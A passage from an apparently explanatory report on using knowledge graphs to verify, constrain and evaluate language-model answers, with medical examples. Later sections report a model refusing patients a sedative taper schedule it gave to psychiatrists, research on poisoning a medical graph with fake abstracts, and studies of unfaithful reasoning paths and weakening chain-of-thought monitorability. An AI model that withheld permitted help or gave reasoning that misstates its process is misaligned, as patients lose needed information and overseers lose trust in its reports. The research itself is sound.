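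More seriously, none of these measures checks whether a triple is true. Suppose an article contains the facts in the medical graph, but the model writes (paracetamol, interacts with, warfarin) instead of (ibuprofen, interacts with, warfarin). The graph still has the same entities, types and relations, so the three structural measures and the hallucination score don't change. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a model could score well on structure while making subtle factual errors.

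Their trial compared nine models at three points in time, using a different news source each time, so it can't separate changes in a model from changes in the news. Between the first two points, the gap between Mistral's ICR and the rule-built graph's shrank from 0.52 to 0.25, mostly because the rule-built graph's ICR fell by 0.22. Mistral's rose by only 0.05.

The trial showed that software can compute the measures and that models score differently on them, but it didn't test the alarm. The paper reports no weights, no value of $\lambda$ and no alerts, and three points are too few to establish what is normal. The hallucination results are also inconsistent. The text gives rates of 2% to 8% for most models, whereas the table gives scores from 0.28 to 0.95, which would mean 28% to 95%. Gupta and colleagues describe the scores as approximations from a simplified version of their check.

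### Models trained only on a graph

When an ordinary model gives a wrong answer, researchers usually can't tell whether it forgot the fact, never saw it or learned a false version. Hron, Culp and colleagues at Google DeepMind removed this uncertainty by training models from scratch only on triples from Google's Knowledge Graph (*Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, 2024). They gave each model the first two parts of a triple and counted its completion as a hallucination if it matched none of the recorded answers.

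The models had between 3 million and 1.6 billion parameters. For a fixed set of facts, larger models and longer training produced fewer hallucinations. The largest model, trained for longest on the smallest set, was still wrong about 5% of the time on facts it had seen. Always choosing its most probable answer cut this to 1.5%, but the model then gave fewer of the correct answers to questions with several, such as who wrote a paper.

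Getting close to the lowest rate took at least 20 passes through the data, when developers at the time typically used one or a few. It also took models about ten times larger than the standard formula recommended for that amount of text. Adding more facts made a model of the same size worse, because it had more to memorize. On facts left out of training, every model was wrong at least half the time, and very long training eventually made them wrong more often.

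Hron and colleagues also trained detectors to recognize each model's hallucinations. They measured precision across all levels of recall, found that the detectors did worse on larger models, and concluded that larger models' hallucinations are harder to detect. But precision falls as errors become rarer, just as it would for the medical screen, so their measure depends on how often a model hallucinates, although they state that it doesn't. The larger models' errors may also have been subtler, but this experiment can't separate the effect of subtlety from that of rarity.

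Later work mostly supports the finding on size. In Giordano and Razniewski's 2026 comparison of ten open models, those with more parameters generally had higher F1 scores, but Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion parameters, scored lower than a Gemma model with 12 billion. Ordinary text also repeats well-known facts in many wordings, unlike a graph that states each fact once. Davidson and colleagues found that GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 recalled widely reported share prices much better than old lottery numbers. The 5% error rate from 2024 is therefore not a forecast for current models. Neither of the newer studies repeated the experiment with detectors.

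### Looking for a graph's concepts inside a model

All of these tests rely on what a model writes. Researchers can also look for a graph's concepts in the model's activations, such as its hidden states. *Knowledge Graphs for Empirical Concept Retrieval* (Tětková, Scheidt and colleagues, 2024) uses the graph to define a concept and collect examples of it. A user who types "apple" first chooses between the Wikidata entries for the fruit and the company. The program then gathers Wikipedia sentences or Wikimedia images linked to that entry and to its narrower concepts.

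A probe then learns to separate the activations for these examples from those for random ones. The direction that best separates them is called a concept activation vector. Tětková and colleagues tested two text models and two image models, usually with 200 examples of the concept and 200 random ones.

The directions partly matched the graph's hierarchy. In one test, the researchers took three concepts, two of which belonged to the same group, and checked which pair had the most similar directions. The related pair was the most similar about 90% of the time for fruits and motor vehicles and about 60% for sports, compared with a third by chance.

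But a direction also depends on the examples used to find it. When only the random examples changed, the average similarity between the resulting directions was 0.59 to 0.86, where 1 means identical. When the images of the concept came from a different collection, the similarity fell to between 0.15 and 0.5. For instance, if most of the photographs in one collection show sheep in fields, a classifier for "sheep" may partly learn to recognize grass.

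As with any probe, even a stable direction doesn't show that the model uses the concept. The formula for a token's score, $\ell_y = h^\top W_y$, shows why. Let $h$ be the last hidden state and $v$ the direction for "anticoagulant". Strengthening the concept by an amount $a$ changes the score to

$$(h + av)^\top W_y = \ell_y + a\,v^\top W_y.$$

If $v$ is at right angles to $W_y$, the last term is zero. A classifier could then read "anticoagulant" perfectly from $h$, although the concept had no effect on whether the model wrote "ibuprofen". A direction in an earlier layer can similarly have no effect on later computation.

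To test whether the model uses the concept, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. For example, they could remove the "anticoagulant" direction while the model answers a question about warfarin, and check whether it still warns against ibuprofen. They would also need to remove other directions of similar size for comparison, since damaging any part of the hidden state might change the answer.

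## What happens when the graph is incomplete, out of date, wrong or tampered with?

Whether developers use a graph to restrict, check, train or test a model, the result depends on which facts the graph contains. When a fact is missing, a program can at least report that it found nothing, but it can't tell from a lookup alone that a triple is false.

### When the right fact is missing

Some checkers, such as Alber and colleagues' medical screen, treat missing facts as false. If someone deletes (ibuprofen, interacts with, warfarin) from the medical graph, such a checker will reject a chatbot's correct warning that ibuprofen interacts with warfarin and accept the false claim that it doesn't.

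Constrained decoding fails differently, because a system such as GCR masks every token that leaves the graph's paths. The only path from warfarin is now warfarin → is a → anticoagulant. If someone asks which painkiller interacts with warfarin, the model may have learned about the interaction in training and give "interacts with" a high probability, but the mask sets that probability to zero. The model has to write a path that is valid but doesn't answer the question.

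The loss of accuracy depends on which facts are missing. *MissDiag* (2026) tested four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on graphs with facts removed. Removing facts at random lowered F1 by 5 to 11 points, while removing facts next to the answer at the same level lowered it by 13 to 21 points. Questions with several correct answers suffered most. Their average F1 was only 54.5 with the full graph, and it fell by 30 points when the missing facts were next to the answers. *Explore-over-Graph* (2026) likewise suggests that an uneven pattern in its results depended on which triples were missing and which other paths remained. High overall coverage therefore does not ensure accurate answers if the graph lacks facts that the questions depend on.

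A graph with gaps can be worse than no graph. Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026), in *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified*, randomly deleted 20% or 40% of the triples needed to answer WebQSP and CWQ questions. They tested Think-on-Graph, in which a language model explores the graph one hop at a time. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it answered about 20% of WebQSP questions correctly at both deletion rates, while the same model answered 39.7% correctly from memory. They didn't run Think-on-Graph on the complete graph, so part of the shortfall may come from the small model being bad at exploring.

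### How much is missing

To measure a graph's coverage, researchers need a list of facts from another source. For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) got one by having GPT-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory. The model began with the engineer Vannevar Bush, then wrote about the subjects linked from that article, and so on. Wikipedia had articles on 56.7% of a random sample of 1,000 subjects.

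A second language model then compared up to ten claims per article with Wikipedia. Subjects further from the start tended to be more obscure:

| Links from the first article | Subjects found in Wikipedia | Claims supported | Claims contradicted | Claims unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 184 of 200 | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| 4 | 134 of 200 | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
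| 6 | 102 of 200 | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

The percentages for claims include only subjects with a Wikipedia article, so even when an article existed, it often didn't show whether a claim was true or false. Six links from the start, a checker that treated missing evidence as falsehood would have rejected 44% of the claims, although Wikipedia contradicted only 1%.

Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model makes no more false claims about obscure subjects than about well-known ones, and that the evidence instead fails to cover its knowledge. The data don't establish this, because at six links the share of true claims could be anywhere from 56% to 99%, depending on how many of the unverifiable ones are true. *LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), a companion paper about the project's website, more cautiously describes the unverifiable claims as "long-tail knowledge or plausible hallucination".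 Other sources can settle some of them. On the page about a computational linguistics conference, six of ten claims couldn't be verified with Wikipedia, but a selection of other websites supported five of those six.

These figures describe an encyclopedia's coverage, which can differ greatly from a graph's. Wikipedia contains details that nobody has entered in Wikidata, and Wikidata has entries for many things that have no Wikipedia article. The closest figures for graphs come from the narrower tests described earlier. Lavrinovics and colleagues found good Wikidata paths for about 23% of their questions, though some of the failures came from linking or from questions that no short path could answer. Alber and colleagues found 11% of true relationships in UMLS, but that is weak evidence about graphs designed to record treatments and interactions.

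### Facts that Wikidata gets wrong

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates the size of language models by testing how many obscure facts they know. The test has seven levels of difficulty, and many of the harder questions come from Wikidata. After a first round of results, Li audited the Wikidata questions in the three hardest levels. Li reports 557 such questions in the text, but the paper's breakdown lists 341 at those levels and 557 across all seven.

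The audit led to 119 changes, only four of which corrected a fact. Li reworded 64 questions and replaced 51. Many had been ambiguous, such as "In what year was Putnam founded?", which could refer to a town in Connecticut or a county in Florida. This is the entity linking problem again, and correcting Wikidata wouldn't solve it.

To find replacements, Li drew new facts from Wikidata in ten rounds and checked about 120 of them by hand against other web sources. The share that passed varied widely by type:

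| Type of fact | Passed the web check |
|---|---|
| Where a river ends | 100% |
| Year an institution or place was founded | about 95% |
| Founder of an organization | 75% |
| Sculptor | about 70% |
| Screenwriter | 50% |
| Company headquarters | 25% |

Most of the headquarters failures came from outdated entries. Wikidata still placed the streaming company Roku in Los Gatos, for example, although Roku had moved to San Jose in 2019. The sculptor errors occurred because Wikidata's "creator" field sometimes contained the foundry that cast a bronze instead of the artist. *L'Homme qui marche I*, for instance, was listed under the foundry Susse Frères instead of Alberto Giacometti.

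The 25% figure is weak evidence about Wikidata as a whole. Li gives no separate count for headquarters, but according to an appendix, the ranking comes from four rounds totalling 93 checks, or about nine for each of the ten types. If the headquarters result was two out of eight, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 65%.

The way Li chose the facts also makes errors more likely to appear. A question reached the hardest levels when most or all of six reference models disagreed with Wikidata. If Wikidata is out of date and the models give the current answer, the program marks them wrong and the question looks extremely difficult. Li found that after the audit corrected some answers, those questions dropped from level seven to level five, because models that had been marked wrong were right.

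A checker using Wikidata's old entry for Roku would mark the correct statement "Roku has its headquarters in San Jose" as contradicted, and a guardrail might then replace San Jose with the wrong city.

### Adding a verdict of "unknown"

The simplest repair for missing facts is to stop treating them as false. Kitzelmann (2026), in *Constrained Entity Selection under Partial Knowledge for LLM-Based Knowledge Graph QA*, turns a question into conditions and gives each candidate answer one of three verdicts on each condition:

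| Condition | Triple is in the graph | Triple is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The answer must have this relation | Satisfied | Unknown |
| The answer must not have this relation | Violated | Unknown |

A third kind of condition concerns the answer's type, which the method assumes the graph always records. The program removes only candidates that violate a condition, then ranks the rest by support, which is the share of the type and "must have" conditions each satisfies.

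For "Which drug treats pain but does not interact with warfarin?", the program removes ibuprofen because the graph contains the interaction. It keeps paracetamol, whose interaction with warfarin is unknown.

Kitzelmann tested the method on Hetionet, a graph of drugs, diseases and side effects. For questions about which compounds treat a disease, filtering raised precision only from 0.66 to 0.70. For questions that also excluded a side effect, it raised precision from 0.17 to 0.62. The first gain was small because, under the method's rules, a missing "treats" link never counts against a candidate, so filtering could remove only candidates that weren't compounds.

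No correct answer was lost in either test, but the design guaranteed this because Kitzelmann took the correct answers from the graph. Kitzelmann mixed in wrong answers, including some meant to violate the conditions. A language model's real mistakes might be much harder to filter out.

A second test removed 10% of the relevant links, and precision on the exclusion questions fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Missing links could be dangerous in the medical graph. Without the triple linking ibuprofen to warfarin, the program keeps ibuprofen and gives it full support, because ibuprofen is a drug and treats pain. The support score ignores "must not have" conditions, since a missing link can never satisfy them. A user who saw only the score could not tell that the interaction was unknown.

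The method also assumes that every triple in the graph is true. If a triple is false or outdated, the method marks a correct answer as "violated" and removes it. The third verdict therefore helps with gaps in the graph but not with errors like those reported in Li's audit.

### Filling gaps from the model's memory

Another approach is to add the missing facts. Generate-on-Graph (GoG), a method from 2024, follows a graph until it reaches a gap, then asks the language model to supply the missing triple from memory. If the graph lacks warfarin's interactions, the model might supply (warfarin, interacts with, ibuprofen), which GoG accepts before continuing.

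In Kang and colleagues' tests at the 40% deletion rate, GoG correctly answered 39.3% of CWQ questions and 64.0% of WebQSP questions, compared with 10.7% and 20.7% for Think-on-Graph.

The added triples were much worse than the answers. Because Kang and colleagues had deleted the missing triples themselves, they could compare the triples GoG added with the originals. Only 2.6% of the added triples matched a deleted one on CWQ, and 13.5% did on WebQSP. The comparison was strict, so a true fact counted as a failure if it was worded differently or had never been in the graph. Even so, these are very low rates for facts that a system might show to users as evidence.

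Kang and colleagues explain how a model can give decent answers despite poor triples. They checked whether each of GoG's correct CWQ answers could be reached through the graph. For 66.1% of them, the graph's remaining true triples were enough. Another 30.5% had no path even with the added triples, so the model had evidently answered from memory. Only 3.4% depended on an added triple that had no supporting text.

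GoG's additions are hard for an overseer to justify because they rarely lead to a correct answer and, once in the graph, look like any other fact.

### Accepting new facts only with a source

Kang and colleagues' own method, TGComplete, searches Wikipedia articles for the missing fact and leaves the gap open if it finds too little support. First, it extracts a candidate from the passages it retrieves. It rejects the candidate if the graph already contains a different value for a relation that should have only one, such as a date of birth. Otherwise, it calculates a score:

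$$s = 0.35\,s_{\text{articles}} + 0.65\,s_{\text{model}}$$

Here $s_{\text{articles}}$ rises from 0 to 1 with the number of articles that mention both entities in the same passage. A language model judges whether the passages support the triple, and $s_{\text{model}}$ is 1 for yes, 0.6 for uncertain and 0 for no. TGComplete accepts the triple if $s$ is at least 0.5. Otherwise, it searches again, up to two times.

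Suppose the candidate is (ibuprofen, interacts with, warfarin). If the model answers yes, the score is at least 0.65 and the triple passes. If the model is uncertain, its answer contributes 0.39 to the score, and the triple can still pass if enough articles mention both drugs, even if they only list the two as common medicines.

This table compares the two methods at the 40% deletion rate, with 300 questions from each set:

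| | GoG, CWQ | TGComplete, CWQ | GoG, WebQSP | TGComplete, WebQSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 39.3% | 38.3% | 64.0% | 68.3% |
| Triples added | 507 | 158 | 370 | 257 |
| Added triples that matched a deleted one | 2.6% | 15.2% | 13.5% | 21.4% |
| Added triples that a separate model judged to have textual support | 2.3% | 16.8% | 3.5% | 11.7% |

TGComplete added fewer and better triples, with no detectable loss of accuracy, although the samples were too small to rule out a difference of several points. The method is supposed to accept only facts with a source, but a stricter judge found that the text supported fewer than one in five of the accepted facts (last row).

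TGComplete also rejected correct triples, which made up 24.4% of its rejections on CWQ and 50.2% on WebQSP. These errors rarely changed an answer on either benchmark, but they would matter more to someone building a graph of drug interactions for later use.

These rejections reflect a wider problem that Kang and colleagues call the provenance gap. They searched all 6,040 articles in their collection for a passage stating each filled-in triple known to be correct. Depending on the method and dataset, 76% to 96% of these triples had no such passage. In the case they examined most closely, GoG on CWQ, only 4% of correct triples and 4% of incorrect ones had a supporting passage, so having a source did not indicate whether a triple was true.

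One reason is that databases store many facts that prose rarely states in one place. An article might say that anti-inflammatory painkillers increase the risk of bleeding in patients taking anticoagulants. A pharmacist would see that this covers ibuprofen and warfarin, but the search would miss it because it required both names in one passage. The search also used only Wikipedia. Combining passages or searching medical references could narrow the gap.

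Kang and colleagues attribute TGComplete's higher match rate to its check. This is plausible, but TGComplete also takes its candidates from text instead of the model's memory. They applied the same check to GoG's candidates but didn't report how many of the accepted triples matched deleted ones, so their results don't separate the effect of the check from the effect of using text.

Requiring a source is a poor way to decide which facts are true, but it is still worthwhile when people need to audit the graph, because they can read the source passage and judge it themselves.

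### When a language model builds the graph

Language models now build many knowledge graphs from documents because building them by hand is slow, but the models introduce gaps of their own. *How to Mitigate Information Loss in Knowledge Graphs for GraphRAG* (2025) describes how turning text into triples can discard context and leave relations missing or incomplete. *OMNIA* (2026) notes that language models have trouble extracting facts that a text only implies, and that the resulting graphs often lack the structure that standard gap-filling methods rely on.

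Checking a language model against a graph can also be circular if a language model helped build the graph. Suppose a model misreads a leaflet and adds (ibuprofen, is safe with, warfarin) to the graph. If a chatbot based on the same model makes the same mistake, the checker will find the triple and mark the claim as supported.

How often this happens depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes. Li's study, which compared models' wrong answers about rare facts, offers a rough guide. When GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro were both wrong, they gave the same answer 56% of the time. For models from different companies, the median was zero. This suggests that a graph built by one company's model could be a fairly independent check on another's, but there were exceptions. When Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 and another company's model were both wrong, they gave the same answer 36% to 50% of the time for each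 of four such models, possibly because ERNIE had learned from text that other models wrote. The models in the study were also answering from memory, and two unrelated models might still misread the same confusing table in the same way.

Evaluating a graph can also be circular, if a model that helped build it judges the result. When Kang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 judge triples it had helped to add, it rated 33.7% of them as supported by the text, while a different model rated 14.1% of the same triples as supported. Tests written by a model can have a similar bias. Li used GPT-5 to write questions for only the four easier levels, and about 82% of them ended up in the two easiest, whatever difficulty the prompt specified. Li concludes that a model can't reliably write questions about facts it hasn't learned, and took the questions for the three hardest levels from Wikidata and records of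 computer scientists.

Developers can limit the damage by recording where each triple came from. Liu and colleagues recommend that a system keep graph facts distinguishable from the model's own contributions when it stores its conclusions or acts on them. A checker could then reject a triple as support if its only evidence is an earlier answer from the same model.

### False papers in a medical graph

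People can also corrupt a graph on purpose, and they may not need access to it. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (2024), Yang, Xu and colleagues studied a graph that software had compiled from the abstracts of 3.8 million medical papers. Researchers use such graphs to rank drugs by their relevance to a disease. For 71.3% of the drug–disease pairs tested, adding one machine-written abstract moved the drug from the top 1,000 into the top ten.

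The experiment measured rankings, not verdicts on a chatbot's claims, so it doesn't show how often a guardrail would accept a false claim. But a checker that accepts a single triple as support would be vulnerable to the same kind of false paper. Letting the checker answer "unknown" when the graph lacks a fact wouldn't help, because the false fact is in the graph.

The attack is a particular problem for Alber and colleagues' screen, because its graph comes from PubMed articles and language models also learn from medical literature. A false paper could therefore influence both the model and the graph meant to catch the model's mistakes.

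Peer review helped somewhat. Yang and colleagues built two graphs of the same size, one from peer-reviewed articles and one from preprints, which are papers posted before review. The preprint graph was more vulnerable to attempts to promote a drug for one particular disease. They also tried filtering out suspicious links. A strict filter blocked much of the effect, but it also removed many genuine links, which left gaps in the graph and made it less useful.

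If each triple in a graph records the paper it came from, an editor who learns that a paper is fraudulent can delete everything that depends on it. Nobody can do this reliably with a language model, because its facts are spread across its weights.

### Facts that expire and the cost of upkeep

Even a graph that was perfect when someone built it will become less accurate. Suppose a fact of some type changes $\lambda$ times a year on average, and editors take $d$ years on average to record a change. The share of such facts that is out of date at any moment is roughly

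$$\frac{\lambda d}{1 + \lambda d}.$$

If 5% of companies move their headquarters each year and corrections take two years, about 9% of the graph's headquarters entries will be wrong. Cutting the delay to six months reduces this to 2.4%. The place where a river ends almost never changes, so those entries need hardly any upkeep. An editor with limited time should concentrate on the relations that change fastest and do the most harm when wrong, such as recommended doses.

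Overwriting an old fact can make a checker reject true statements about the past. For example, if an editor replaces Los Gatos with San Jose in Roku's entry, the checker will reject "Roku had its headquarters in Los Gatos in 2018." The graph needs to keep both facts and the dates when each was true. Liu and colleagues describe a system called Zep that also records when each fact entered the graph and when the system marked it as no longer valid. With both kinds of date, an auditor can work out which facts a checker had available on the day it approved an answer. Other systems add new facts alongside the old ones without showing which are current.

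Dates also matter when software looks for conflicts. TGComplete's list of relations with only one value includes "spouse". If the graph still lists a woman's former husband as her spouse, the program will reject her current husband as a contradiction, and the outdated triple will prevent the graph from being corrected. Comparing the dates of the two marriages would avoid this.

Instead of maintaining a graph, a system can search for current information when a question arrives, but this doesn't yet work well. Kang and colleagues tested GoG and TGComplete on 200 questions that required recent facts, including some from 2025. GoG answered 13.5% correctly and TGComplete 14.5%. The questions also required several steps, so outdated knowledge was only part of the difficulty.

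Both approaches take a lot of computation. Kang and colleagues needed about 28 hours to process 6,040 Wikipedia articles for HippoRAG, a system that builds its own graph from text. At that rate, a million articles would take more than six months on the same hardware, and the system would have to process articles again when they changed. TGComplete avoids building a graph in advance, but for each question it took about 1.6 times as long as GoG and called a language model almost six times on average.

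Human checking is harder to scale. Li's ten rounds of repairs used about 10,000 calls to language models and the 120 checks by hand for a test with 557 Wikidata questions. People can check only a tiny fraction of Wikidata's facts this way.

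## Which failures can a graph of facts not see?

If a medical graph were complete and free of errors, and software matched text to it perfectly, a program could use it to catch any false statement about medicine. The program would still pass a dangerous answer made entirely of true statements, and it couldn't check whether the reasoning a model wrote down was the reasoning the model used.

### A dangerous answer with no false statements

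A patient writes, "I take warfarin and my back hurts. What can I take?" A chatbot replies, "Try ibuprofen. It relieves pain, it reduces inflammation and you can buy it without a prescription." The checker extracts three claims, finds a triple for each and marks all three as supported. But the UK National Health Service's *Taking warfarin with other medicines and herbal supplements* says patients on warfarin should not take ibuprofen unless a doctor has agreed, because it increases the chance of bleeding.

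A reply that recommends ibuprofen can be dangerous for a patient who takes warfarin. The graph contains (ibuprofen, interacts with, warfarin), but the checker looks up only the claims in the reply, which doesn't mention warfarin. Adding more medical facts to the graph can't solve this, because whether the reply is dangerous depends on the patient.

The checker therefore needs facts about the patient and a rule for using them. If an answer $A$ recommends drug $x$ to a patient who takes drug $y$, the rule could be

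$$\text{recommends}(A, x) \wedge \text{takes}(\text{patient}, y) \wedge (x, \text{interacts with}, y) \in T \;\Rightarrow\; A \text{ must warn about taking } x \text{ with } y.$$

Whether the rule works depends on where the checker can find out about the warfarin:

| Where warfarin appears | Checker reads only the answer | Checker also reads the question | Checker also reads the medical record |
|---|---|---|---|
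| In the question | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Only in the record | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| In neither | Missed | Missed | Missed |

A rule also catches only the kinds of omission its author anticipated. Suppose the chatbot had recommended paracetamol. The NHS considers it safe with warfarin, but advises the lowest dose that controls the pain, because taking more than four 500 mg tablets in 24 hours for longer than a few days may slow clotting. Catching an answer that omits this limit requires another rule, which must specify the dose and duration. If developers instead made the chatbot list every caution in the graph, patients would struggle to find the one that applied to them.

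### How much harm comes from omissions

In medical advice, omissions may cause most of the serious harm. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how far the benefit outweighed the harm. A system made an error if it recommended an inappropriate action or left out an appropriate one.

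The share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. A checker that examines only what an answer contains could therefore have caught fewer than a fifth of the severe errors, even with a perfect graph.

Wu and colleagues also scored a hypothetical adviser who recommended nothing. Doing nothing had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any of the systems tested. Yet an empty answer would pass any check for false claims, because it makes no claims.

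Measuring omissions took a list of about 42 actions per case, each with three expert ratings. A general medical graph doesn't contain such lists, because an action that is essential for one patient may be pointless for another with the same disease. Experts could write lists for common situations and store them in a graph, but that would take far more work than entering drug interactions.

A model may also leave out something it knows. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) contains 60 medical scenarios in which the helpful answer conflicts with the caution that developers train into models. In one, a patient has ten days of the sedative alprazolam left, can't get more, and asks how to reduce the dose safely. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. Claude Opus warned about this in all five of its graded replies but refused each time to give a schedule for reducing the dose. When the question came from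 a psychiatrist, it gave a schedule all five times. A quiz built from a graph would probably have shown that the model knew the relevant facts, but not that it would withhold them from a patient.

Across five models, omissions were worse in the patients' versions than in the doctors' by an average of 0.38 points on a scale from 0 to 4. A second judge put the gap at 0.22. The two versions also differed in wording and clinical detail, so who was asking may not explain the whole gap. The figures for individual models are less reliable. Claude Opus was the main grader and graded its own answers too, and the second judge found almost no gap for Claude Opus.

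The two judges disagreed even more about whether omissions had occurred. Of the 551 responses that the main grading marked as harmful by omission, the second judge found no such harm in 87%. Gringras blames the second judge's scoring guide, because two physicians who used the same guide agreed with that judge about as well as they agreed with each other. The main grading came with a list of six to eight critical actions for each scenario, and a reviewer without such a list may easily overlook what an answer lacks.

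Penalizing false claims but not omissions also gives a model a reason to write less, since any sentence it adds could be penalized and it can leave out a warning without penalty. Gringras describes this incentive in safety training, and it applies equally to a model that learns from a graph checker's verdicts.

### True facts that mislead or help someone do harm

An answer can also include the relevant facts and still mislead. A Danish study followed 51,794 people who took anticoagulants after a blood clot. According to the British Society for Haematology's *NSAIDs boost anticoagulant bleeding risk* (2024), bleeding risk was four times as high among those who also took naproxen, three times with diclofenac and twice with ibuprofen. A chatbot could truthfully write, "Of these three painkillers, ibuprofen had the smallest effect on bleeding," and a patient might conclude that ibuprofen is the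 safe choice, although it doubled the risk.

The graph could contain all three figures, and the checker would confirm the comparison. The patient infers the false claim, which never appears in the text. A language model could write out what a reader would probably conclude, and the checker could look that up too. The verdict would then depend on how well the model predicts readers' conclusions.

A richer graph could help with selections of facts that editors know to be misleading. For instance, a rule could require any comparison of these painkillers to state the risk without them. But there are many ways to select facts, and editors can't write a rule for each one in advance.

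Some true answers are harmful because of what the user intends to do with them. A carer and someone planning to hurt a patient could both ask which painkillers are dangerous with warfarin, and (ibuprofen, interacts with, warfarin) is a correct answer for both. A graph of rules about harmful content, like the one in R²-Guard, might help if the request reveals the purpose, but neither it nor a graph of facts can distinguish the two people if they use the same words.

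Physical injury is only one kind of harm. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) describes a system in which several language models judge medical answers on seven dimensions, including psychological harm, economic harm and harm to a patient's autonomy. A medically accurate answer could score badly on economic harm if it steers a patient towards an expensive brand when a cheap equivalent exists. A graph that includes prices could expose this problem, but it couldn't show whether an accurate prognosis was needlessly cruel.

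### Advice and value judgements

A graph of facts has no triple to match against "You should take ibuprofen", because that advice combines facts with a judgement about what matters. Two patients may face the same risk of bleeding, but one can't sleep because of the pain and would accept the risk, while the other would rather put up with the pain. Good advice could differ between them even though every medical fact is the same.

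A graph can record who gives which advice. For example, the triple (NHS, advises against, ibuprofen with warfarin) states a fact about the NHS, which a program can use to check whether a chatbot has reported the NHS's position correctly. Making the chatbot agree with the NHS is a policy someone has chosen, and the triple doesn't show that the policy is right.

This works best where experts agree. In the NOHARM study, specialists' ratings were within two points of each other for 95.5% of the actions they classed as appropriate or inappropriate. A graph could store such ratings with the experts' names attached. For a question such as how much discomfort justifies extending a dying patient's life, the experts' answers have no special authority over the patient's, and a graph could at most list the considerations.

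### Statements about what the model did

A medical graph also can't verify the statement "I checked your medication list and found no problems," because it describes an event in the conversation, which no collection of facts about drugs includes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that overseers have to judge what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other available evidence.

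A suitable record of actions is fairly easy to make. If the model can open the medication list only through a software tool, the tool can log each request as a timestamped triple, such as (agent, opened, medication list). A checker can then compare the model's statement with the log. The model must not be able to write to the log, or it could record a check that never happened. The log covers only what passes through the tool, so it could show that the list reached the model but not that the model took it into account.

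Intentions are much harder to check. Suppose a pharmacy has told its chatbot to promote ibuprofen, and the chatbot tells a customer, "I suggested ibuprofen because it suits you best." If the instruction is on file, an auditor could find it and suspect that the stated reason is false. If training produced the preference, there may be no document to find. Auditors would then have to test whether the recommendation changes when they remove its supposed cause. They need a similar test to find out whether a model used the reasoning it wrote.

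### Why a valid path may not be the model's reasoning

Suppose a model answers "ibuprofen" to the question "Which painkiller interacts with warfarin?" and gives the path warfarin → interacts with → ibuprofen. It could have arrived there in two ways:

- The model writes the path and uses it to choose the answer.
- The model recognizes from training that ibuprofen is the likely answer, then writes a path that fits.

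The text is identical in both cases, so a program that compares it with a graph must return the same result. The path is valid in both, but it accurately describes the model's reasoning only in the first. Having the model write the path before the answer doesn't guarantee that the description is accurate, because the model may have settled on ibuprofen before it wrote anything.

*RFEval* (2026) requires faithful reasoning to be both consistent with the answer and an influence on it. A reasoning path can be valid in the graph without meeting either requirement.

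To test influence, researchers change the reasoning and see what happens to the answer. *LIFT* (2025) replaces one step of the reasoning $r$ with a false or irrelevant statement, some of them drawn from Wikidata, to produce an altered version $r^{(i)}$. The faithfulness score of step $i$ for question $q$ and answer $a$ is

$$\log p(a \mid q, r) - \log p(a \mid q, r^{(i)}).$$

Suppose the model gives "ibuprofen" a probability of 0.90 after the original path. If changing the path's last entity to paracetamol lowers this to 0.05, the score is $\ln(0.90/0.05) \approx 2.9$, so the answer depended heavily on that step. If the probability falls only to 0.88, the score is about 0.02.

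A low score, however, could mean either that the model ignored the path or that it read the altered path and correctly rejected it as false. Invented facts would remove this ambiguity, because the model would have no basis for rejecting them. But it would then have nothing except the path to rely on, so the test would reveal little about how it handles familiar drugs.

*LIFT* tests reasoning that the model wrote itself, and *When to Trust* (2026) applies a similar idea to paths that a system retrieves from a knowledge graph and gives to the model. It uses prompts that simulate poor paths or faulty reasoning and measures how the output changes. This is more informative for an overseer than confirming that the retrieved path exists, because it shows whether the model's answer depends on the graph.

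Other tests intervene inside the model. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) runs a model on the same question with and without written reasoning. It then copies hidden states from the run without reasoning into the run with reasoning, at the positions of the reasoning tokens, and measures how much less likely the answer becomes. As a control, it copies hidden states at an equal number of random positions elsewhere. If both changes have the same effect, the answer probably didn't rely on the written reasoning.

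Almost any damage to a model's hidden states can change its answer, so *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) uses a stricter test. It replaces the internal representation of one step with that of another and predicts exactly which answer should result. For example, if the original answer was ibuprofen and the substituted step names aspirin, the answer should change to aspirin specifically. On artificial tasks, the stronger of two models used its stated steps more reliably, while the weaker model's answers depended less on its stated steps as the tasks got harder.

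There is also some evidence that written reasoning and direct answers rely on shared internal features. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) looked for features that a model uses both when it reasons in writing and when it answers immediately. On average, these shared features had 88% as much effect on the reasoned answers as the full set of features that predicted the direct answer. The written reasoning is therefore unlikely to be entirely unrelated to how the model reaches its answer. But the paper concludes that a model can use the features either through written reasoning or directly, so the overlap doesn't show which it did for a particular answer.

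Frontier models are also increasingly solving hard problems without showing any reasoning, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). The accompanying technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI, linked the ability to reason without writing to better initial training and to some changes in models' architecture. Models with this ability may still write out their reasoning, and Wang, Low and colleagues describe their measures as imperfect.

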